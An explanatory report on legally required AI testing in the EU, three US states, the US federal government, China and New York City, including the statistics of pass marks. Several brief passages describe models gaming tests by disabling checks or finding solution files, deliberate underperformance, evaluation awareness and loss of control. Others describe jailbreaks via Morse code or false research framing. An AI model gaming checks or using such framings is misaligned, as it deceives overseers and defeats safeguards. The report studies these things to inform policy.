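# Legally required testing of AI systems: how it is designed and where it falls short

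## What counts as a mandated AI test?

A mandated AI test is one that a law or other binding rule requires the developer or user of an AI system to run or let others run. The same test can be voluntary or mandated, depending on whether a developer puts a thousand chemistry questions to its model out of caution or because a statute obliges it to. Some rules require only that the developer give others access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, which is a model built for many uses, like those behind chatbots. The Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, and must state a deadline and the applicable fines in its request.

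Legal texts mention AI testing far more often than they require it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only four binding provisions require an evaluation. Two, in the EU AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, apply to the company that built the model. The other two are a check carried out by the EU's AI Office and a Brazilian judicial resolution on auditing the AI that courts use. Across the sample, the party being evaluated usually carries out the evaluation itself.

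### Kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or does when someone attacks it. The simplest kind is a set of questions. To find out whether a model has graduate-level knowledge of science, a tester gives it several hundred multiple-choice questions and counts the right answers. If the answers are free text, the tester writes a marking guide and often has a second AI model do the marking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance on such tests on behalf of nine countries and the EU. Automatic marking makes the tests easy to run at scale and repeat on other models, but it also encourages testers to measure what a machine can score, which may not be what they wanted to know.

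Task-based tests give the model a job and the tools to do it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, describes an early one by METR, a non-profit that designs safety tests. METR built four agents by putting GPT-4 or an early Claude inside software that let the model run code and control a browser, then set them twelve tasks. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none managed to trick a university student into giving up login details. One agent copied the code of Harvard's login page and produced an unconvincing fake. Both models have long been superseded, but the test format is still used.

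In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail, choosing each attack based on how the last one went. OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before its release, according to *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?* from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University.

Other evaluations measure people's performance. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* gives the example of recording how often users complete a task with and without access to a model. Testers call this a human uplift study when it measures how much the model adds to what a person could already do. For example, one group of novices might plan a laboratory procedure using only an internet search engine, while a second group uses both the search engine and the model. The uplift is the difference between their success rates.

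Trials in realistic settings test the whole system where it will be used. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum describe a case where more such trials might have helped. In 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road on a dark night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never consistently classified her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plans might have called for more testing at night.

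### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Any of these methods can be used to test a model's capability, propensity or safeguards, and hacking shows how the three differ. To test capability, a tester switches off the model's refusals, directs it to a practice server with a known weakness and sees whether it breaks in. To test propensity, the tester assigns an ordinary job, such as repairing a database, in which breaking into a colleague's account would be a shortcut, and counts how often the model takes it. To test safeguards, the measures a developer adds to prevent misuse, testers try to persuade the released version to help with a break-in that it should refuse. The results can differ, since a model may be skilled at hacking and never hack unasked, but have safeguards that fail the first time a user disguises a request.

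*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), notes that testing has concentrated on capabilities rather than propensities, which are tendencies to behave in particular ways. To estimate risk, testers need to know what dangerous things a system can do, and then how likely it is to do them, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

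The distinction between capabilities and propensities has entered regulation through the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code showing developers of general-purpose models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists offensive hacking and the ability to recognise an evaluation as capabilities. It lists discriminatory bias, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness" as propensities. Lawlessness means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have.

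Nearly all these tests examine behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that researchers do not yet understand the internal workings of models well enough to judge safety from them. A tester therefore has to infer competence from performance, and this inference can easily be wrong. For example, a model that refuses to answer a chemistry question scores zero, as does a model that does not know the answer.

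Elicitation is the work of closing that gap. Testers reword instructions, give the model more computing time to reason, provide tools and extra attempts, remove its refusals, or train it further on the kind of task being tested. The International Network warns that too little effort hides abilities the model has, while too much tuning on the same questions inflates the score because the tester has fitted the method to the test. It proposes dividing the questions into separate groups: two to five for a first look, about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score only. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers should at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it would have in real use.

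### What a pass and a fail show

A model fails a test for danger by doing the dangerous thing, such as writing an attack program that works. One such result proves that the danger exists, provided that the test was sound. Testers have to check this because models sometimes score highly by looking up answers online, disabling the checks on their work, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The International Network therefore advises testers to read the transcripts.

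A pass proves much less, because it shows only that these testers did not find the danger in this version of the model with the prompts, tools and time they had. METR's agents failed to deceive the student, and METR concluded that casual users of those models were highly unlikely to get close to a self-replicating agent, provided they could not fine-tune the model (train it further). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may turn out to do. Even a trivial change in how a request is written can expose a danger that tests missed. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. It concludes that tests cannot yet rule out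 a given harmful capability or behaviour.

A model can pass a long series of tests and still fail in use. Suppose that it fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and that testers draw *n* requests at random from real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent only when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both settings, so the real failure rate may be higher. It also does not account for attackers, who search for wording that makes the model fail instead of choosing requests at random.

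The European Commission's chapter makes some allowance for this by requiring developers to add a safety margin for weak elicitation and later gains in capability when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The position is roughly reversed for tests of whether a product can do something useful. A car that stops within the required distance has shown that it can, at least on that track and at that speed. Much of the legal experience with compulsory testing comes from products of this sort.

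### Three ways to require a test

A law can specify the test and the pass mark. It can require a result and let the company decide how to demonstrate it. Or it can require the company to write a testing plan and follow it.

The last idea comes from the general study of regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) observed that a regulator can intervene at three stages of a firm's work. Technology-based rules govern the firm's actions by prescribing equipment or steps. Performance-based rules govern its output, such as the amount of pollution. Management-based rules govern its planning by requiring it to study its own hazards, decide how to control them and keep to its decisions. Coglianese and Lazer class a compulsory product-safety test as a performance standard. For AI, it helps to split that class by who chooses the test, because what testers find depends largely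 on which test is chosen.

A **fixed test** is one the regulator chooses. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the standard test for any brakes, because the task is narrow and the criteria for success are well understood. Among rules written for AI, China's requirements for public chatbots are of this type. They include banks of test questions and minimum pass rates.

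**Required results.** The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include some medical software, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision explained what level is appropriate. A minimum percentage alone would not solve the problem. If two moles in a hundred are cancerous, a program that calls every mole harmless is 98 per cent accurate but medically useless. A developer of a melanoma detector therefore has to decide which errors count, and how heavily, before measuring its accuracy.

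**The firm's own plan.** California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The section itself specifies no thresholds or tests.

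The food industry shows how a planning rule works. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that rarely catches microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing and find the points where it could control them. The plant sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. The government doesn't have to approve the plan beforehand, but inspectors can read it and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rule regardless of its plan.

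Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules work best where firms differ greatly from one another and regulators have trouble measuring the outcome. A firm knows its own process better than the regulator does and may find cheaper or better controls. Coglianese and Crum think AI fits this description because the products vary so much, change so fast and serve so many purposes that no uniform test could cover them. They point to falls in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness after governments adopted planning rules in those fields. The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking results, because a meat inspector can culture a sample to learn whether a plan worked, while a regulator checking an AI developer's plan needs a good test of the model, which was missing when lawmakers left the planning to the developer. Coglianese and Lazer also acknowledge that uncertainty over what counts as good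 management is a difficulty of the approach.

### "Evaluation" without a definition

Many laws require "evaluation" without defining the word, so it is often hard to tell from the text which of these designs applies. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, but names no protocol. The glossary of the Code of Practice defines model evaluation only as "a systemic risk assessment technique". The European Commission's chapter gives examples, including question sets, task-based tests, red-teaming and human uplift studies, and requires some open-ended testing, but the developer selects the methods.

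California's SB 53 requires assessments of catastrophic risk but does not specify how much of an assessment must consist of running the model. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy", "model weight" and "property", but not "assessment" or "evaluation", although its main duties depend on "assessment". The two words can refer to different activities. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes risk assessment as looking ahead to what might go wrong and how badly, and evaluation as running the system to see whether it does.

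El Filali and Bedar find the same lack of detail in American federal guidance on AI risk and on the use of AI in drug regulation. They think it is deliberate, because methods change so quickly that a detailed rule would soon be obsolete. Convergence Analysis explained it differently in 2024, saying that legislators could not name reliable safety tests because none existed. Tests for general-purpose models are even harder to write into law. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), a good evaluation of a single-task system has a defined objective, covers the intended uses and gives the same result when someone else repeats it. Unlike a melanoma detector, a chatbot has no defined objective or known range of inputs, so the developer chooses which of its many possible uses to test unless the law specifies them.

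## Which tests does the law require of the most advanced models?

None of the laws on frontier models in the EU and the United States specifies a test that a model must pass. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models and its Code of Practice describes how thorough the evaluation should be. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 closely resemble the Californian law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has only a voluntary scheme.

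| Law | Developers covered | Testing duty | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Those with a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", normally one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
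| California SB 53 | Those with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it and publish summaries of the results | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
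| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus an outside audit of compliance | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Similar to California's |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Companies that choose to take part | None; voluntary early access for the government | Order of 2 June 2026 | None |

### Which developers the laws cover

The EU and the three states identify advanced models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the states' is 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU rules alone. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The states set their threshold in statute, although California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change it.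 In AGORA's copy of the Californian statute, the total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training a model in stages.

The states also set a revenue threshold. Most of their requirements apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very large model and few customers must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. The EU has no revenue test, so the same start-up would have to complete a full evaluation before putting the model on the European market, although the EU's code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports.

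### The EU duty and the code behind it

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes specifically from highly capable models and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on them. It also has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Developers must evaluate these models, a duty the article sets out in a single sentence. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

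A developer can show that it has met these duties by following the Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have agreed to do. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the Commission has requested), developers can follow that instead. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to satisfy the Commission by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means".

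A developer is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states at the start that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It is still the most detailed account of what Article 55 requires in practice, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under it when setting a fine.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

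- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, if the model makes them much easier to cause or much more harmful.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, if the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation, in which the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

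Developers must also search for systemic risks beyond these four, and the code suggests that they consider public mental health, privacy and the concentration of power, among many others. For each of the four, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take further measures, which can include withholding the model, and repeat the assessment.

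The EU scheme therefore contains pass marks, but each developer sets its own. One company might put a model in its top tier for hacking if it can find an unknown flaw in a web browser, while another might do so only if the model can break into a defended corporate network without human help. Both tiers are measurable, but the same model could be over one company's limit and well under the other's.

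### What makes an evaluation good enough

The code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. In its glossary, state of the art means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice". Best practice is the method that developers of such models accept as the best at the time. The standard therefore rises as methods improve, without any change in the law. It also leaves developers unsure whether they have complied, because someone has to decide where the forefront lies.

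Evaluations must also have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test itself. A test in which a model tries to break into ten practice servers would lack it if the model had seen the solutions during training, or if ten servers were too few to tell skill from luck. External validity means the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. Results on practice servers that nobody defends may reveal little about an attack on a bank with a security team. Reproducibility means another team using the same data, code and conditions would get a consistent result.

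Samwald and colleagues list ways to demonstrate each quality. For internal validity, they suggest large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and close inspection of what the model did. For reproducibility, a developer can give the AI Office its test data and code, or have an outside party repeat the test. For external validity, the developer can document the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. These last suggestions are weaker, because a developer could accurately describe how its practice servers differ from a bank's network without learning whether the results carry over.

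Testers should also have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing for, and the code accepts a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field as evidence. They need adequate access to the model, which may include its internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Their methods for eliciting the model's capabilities must reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms.

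How thoroughly a developer must test its safeguards depends on how much it relies on them. Refusals matter little in a model that lacks the knowledge to help someone make a nerve agent, but if the model has that knowledge and only a filter keeps users from getting it, the developer can justify release only if the filter works. The code requires developers to test safeguards under attack, which can involve jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) or fine-tuning attacks (further training that stops the model refusing). The developer has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them and how likely they are to become less effective. It must then compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability, so that the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

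### Outside evaluators and two exemptions

Under the code, both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. It also needs expertise in the risk, good information security and an agreement to protect any confidential material it sees. The developer must give it adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse its test runs without permission.

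A developer may proceed without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code does not specify how large that allowance should be.

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would make the harm more likely. Developers make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model that is better at hacking than its reference but no better at chemistry might need outside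 testers only for hacking.

This exemption spares developers from repeating expensive tests on minor variants, and a model that sets new records will rarely qualify. But a model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as the reference without ever having gone through the full assessment, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption also relies partly on quick benchmarks, which may miss an ability that takes effort to elicit.

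Outside testing continues after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version, and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, which include reporting flaws responsibly and not intentionally disrupting the service.

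### What the AI Office receives and what it can do

A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The report must justify accepting the model's risks and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also contain all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads the samples may be able to tell whether the model scored low because it couldn't do the task or because it refused.

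The report must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, or explain why the developer used none. It must state whether and how their input affected the decision to release, but the code does not let the evaluators veto a release. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public may see much less, because the developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

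Developers have had to meet their duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

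The European Commission's *Article 101* text sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

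According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussion with developers, and it may use its formal powers, including fines, where this is not sufficient. It had been holding such discussions for a year before the powers took effect, and planned to continue or intensify them. Officials and companies may therefore work out much of what "state-of-the-art" means in practice in talks that outsiders cannot easily follow.

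The EU has postponed its testing rules for high-risk AI systems, but not the Article 55 duties of developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The new date for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

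### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws concern "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than the EU's systemic risk. California's definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

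The Californian definition does not include manipulation of the public. It also excludes ordinary help for a human hacker, because a cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. A human uplift study of hacking would therefore address a risk that is named in the EU code but not covered by the Californian definition.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of internal use.

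Suppose one company promises to test for biological weapons risk with a human uplift study, and another promises a multiple-choice test. Nothing in the statute's wording makes the multiple-choice test inadequate. If both then run only multiple-choice tests, the first company has broken the law and the second has not. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so its promise to run a particular test is binding only while the framework includes it.

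New York's wording is somewhat stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording may give the state more grounds to object to a vague framework, but the developer still chooses the tests.

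California's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistently good enough to protect the public. The law made the existing practice compulsory and added penalties. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Rapid change is a good reason not to write a particular set of questions into law, but a weaker reason for having no standards of test quality, since a requirement that results be reproducible would not become obsolete with each new model.

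When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the longer document that companies usually issue with a model. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, along with their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Unlike the EU code, the Californian and New York statutes do not separately require outside evaluation, so a company whose framework doesn't promise any could report that there was none.

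Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally. The state laws therefore give the public more information than the EU code guarantees, but state officials receive far less of the underlying test evidence than the AI Office does.

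California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is the same for a first violation and rises to $3 million for each later one. Both states can fine a developer for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or departing from its own framework, but not simply for releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous. In New York, the attorney general brings the cases, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, a single fine in either state would be very small compared with the EU's maximum.

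New York and Illinois have added administrative requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. It must also help pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. Illinois has a similar filing rule, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a current statement. From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit of whether developers followed the required procedures, but the audit will not assess whether their models are safe.

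### The federal order

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, asks AI companies to let the federal government examine powerful new models before their public release. It also provides for classified benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that the government keeps secret. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework for evaluating new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official gave no details, and the White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer faces no penalty under it for releasing a model without letting the government examine it first.

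## What does a fixed test with a pass mark prove?

Passing a fixed test shows that a system reached the pass mark on one set of questions. The result can be used to estimate how often the system would fail on similar questions, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of requests. China's standard for public chatbots sets the number of questions, the subjects they cover and the pass marks. New York City's law on hiring software specifies a calculation but sets no pass mark.

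### China's question banks

In China, a company needs a licence before it offers the public a chatbot that could shape public opinion. The tests behind the application come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other AI companies helped draft the new standard. It is formally a recommendation, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's article in the newsletter ChinaTalk about the 2024 draft, describes compliance as necessary but not sufficient for a licence.

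The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are political or concern public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, including breaches of copyright and trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance. No entry specifically covers helping people build weapons or hack computers.

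Developers have to pass three tests of the model's answers:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Required refusals | 500 questions covering the 17 political and discrimination risks | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
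| Needless refusals | 500 harmless questions on 13 sensitive subjects | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

The standard limits needless refusals because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on required refusals. The harmless questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other topics, so that developers cannot simply block whole subjects. The 90 per cent mark is in the body of the standard, while the bank sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods.

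The standard fixes the size and coverage of the question banks, but the developers write the questions. They must update each bank at least once a month, a requirement Bit Wise attributes to changes in what the government censors. They also maintain a library of at least 10,000 filtering keywords, updated weekly, and submit their question banks to the authorities with the licence application.

Developers run the tests too. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said almost none had, according to Bit Wise. The authorities then run their own tests before release. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, said provincial regulators often demanded higher scores than the draft required. It recommended at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions for the main bank and a refusal rate of 97 per cent. In a December 2025 summary of China's standards for generative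 AI, CSET wrote that it was unclear how far companies would follow them while rushing to develop new models.

A score of 90 per cent does not mean that one in ten answers to the public is unsafe. The mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, and the finished service must also screen what users type. The test questions concentrate on the listed risks, whereas most people ask chatbots about other things.

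### What the score says about the failure rate

Even a model that answers *n* independent questions without a failure may fail on up to about 3/*n* of similar requests, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

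For 2,000 questions without a failure, the bound is 0.15 per cent, or up to 15,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. The real rate may be far lower, even zero, but 2,000 questions are too few to show it. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, a developer would need about three million questions without a failure.

China's pass marks allow many failures, so 3/*n* does not apply to a model that only just passes. The bound for such a model comes from the same reasoning, with the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer in place of the chance of seeing none:

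| Questions | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 (the most that China's safe-answer test allows) | 11.7% | 1.17 million |
| 300 | 15 (the most that its required-refusal test allows) | 7.6% | 760,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 580,000 |

Luck matters most for models close to the pass mark. A model that gives unsafe answers to 11 per cent of such questions should fail the safe-answer test, but on a random sample of 1,000 questions it would pass about one time in six. A model with a true rate of 9 per cent should pass, but it would fail about one time in eight. A larger sample makes both errors less likely.

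The last row of the table matters because 50 is the minimum number of questions for each political or discrimination risk. The minimum for each of the other 14 risks is 20. A model that answered all 50 questions on age discrimination safely could still fail on more than one in twenty similar questions.

The pass mark also applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. If a bank of 2,000 contains 50 questions on age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could answer all of these unsafely and use only a quarter of its 100 permitted failures. It could do the same for two more risks and still pass if it did well on the rest. The test for needless refusals has a similar gap. If a bank of 500 has the minimum of 20 history questions, a model that refused to discuss Chinese history at all would refuse about 4 per cent of the sample, which is within the limit.

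All these figures assume that the questions are independent. A developer could reach 2,000 by writing 200 questions and rewording each one nine times. If the model always passes or fails all ten versions of a question together, the test provides only 200 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.15 to 1.5 per cent.

### Why the bound does not extend to other requests

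The bound holds only for requests like those in the test, just as an opinion poll taken in one country applies only to voters there. If a type of request has no chance of appearing in the test, the score gives no direct evidence of how the model handles it, however many questions the test includes.

Suppose a model answers 2,000 plainly worded questions without a failure. In use, 1 per cent of its requests come from people who disguise what they want, and the model gives an unsafe answer to half of those. That makes 50,000 failures in 10 million requests, more than three times the supposed maximum of 15,000. The arithmetic behind the maximum was correct, but it applied only to plainly worded questions.

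Bit Wise makes a similar point about China's draft standard, which tested models with single questions and answers and did not require anyone to try to trick them. In an invented example, a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests and the model refuses to answer. The user then claims to be researching foreign media misinformation about the event and asks for examples, which the model supplies. The model would have passed a test that stopped at the first question. Bit Wise adds that this trick is too simple to work on real Chinese chatbots, partly because services usually close the conversation after a refusal.

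An attacker who finds a wording that makes the model fail can reuse it and share it. The failure rate then depends on how many people learn that wording, which no test sample taken before its discovery could have measured. A developer can also raise a model's score by tuning it to the test questions, which makes the score a poor guide even to other questions on the same subjects.

### New York's audit of hiring software

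New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, and combinations of these. For software that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, called the selection rate, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

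American regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a rough guide, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests that a hiring practice may put a group at a disadvantage, but it does not settle whether the practice is illegal. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that Local Law 144 requires no particular ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.75, or even 0.3, can comply by publishing the figure and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

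The same ratio of 0.75 can be weak or very strong evidence of a real difference, depending on the number of applicants. Even if a tool had no tendency to favour men or women, a gap of at least ten percentage points between two groups of 100 would arise by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 in each group, it would almost never happen.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. All four work at Holistic AI, which sells such audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 85, and 20 of the men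 but only 5 of the women do, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate, although the published ratio is still 1.

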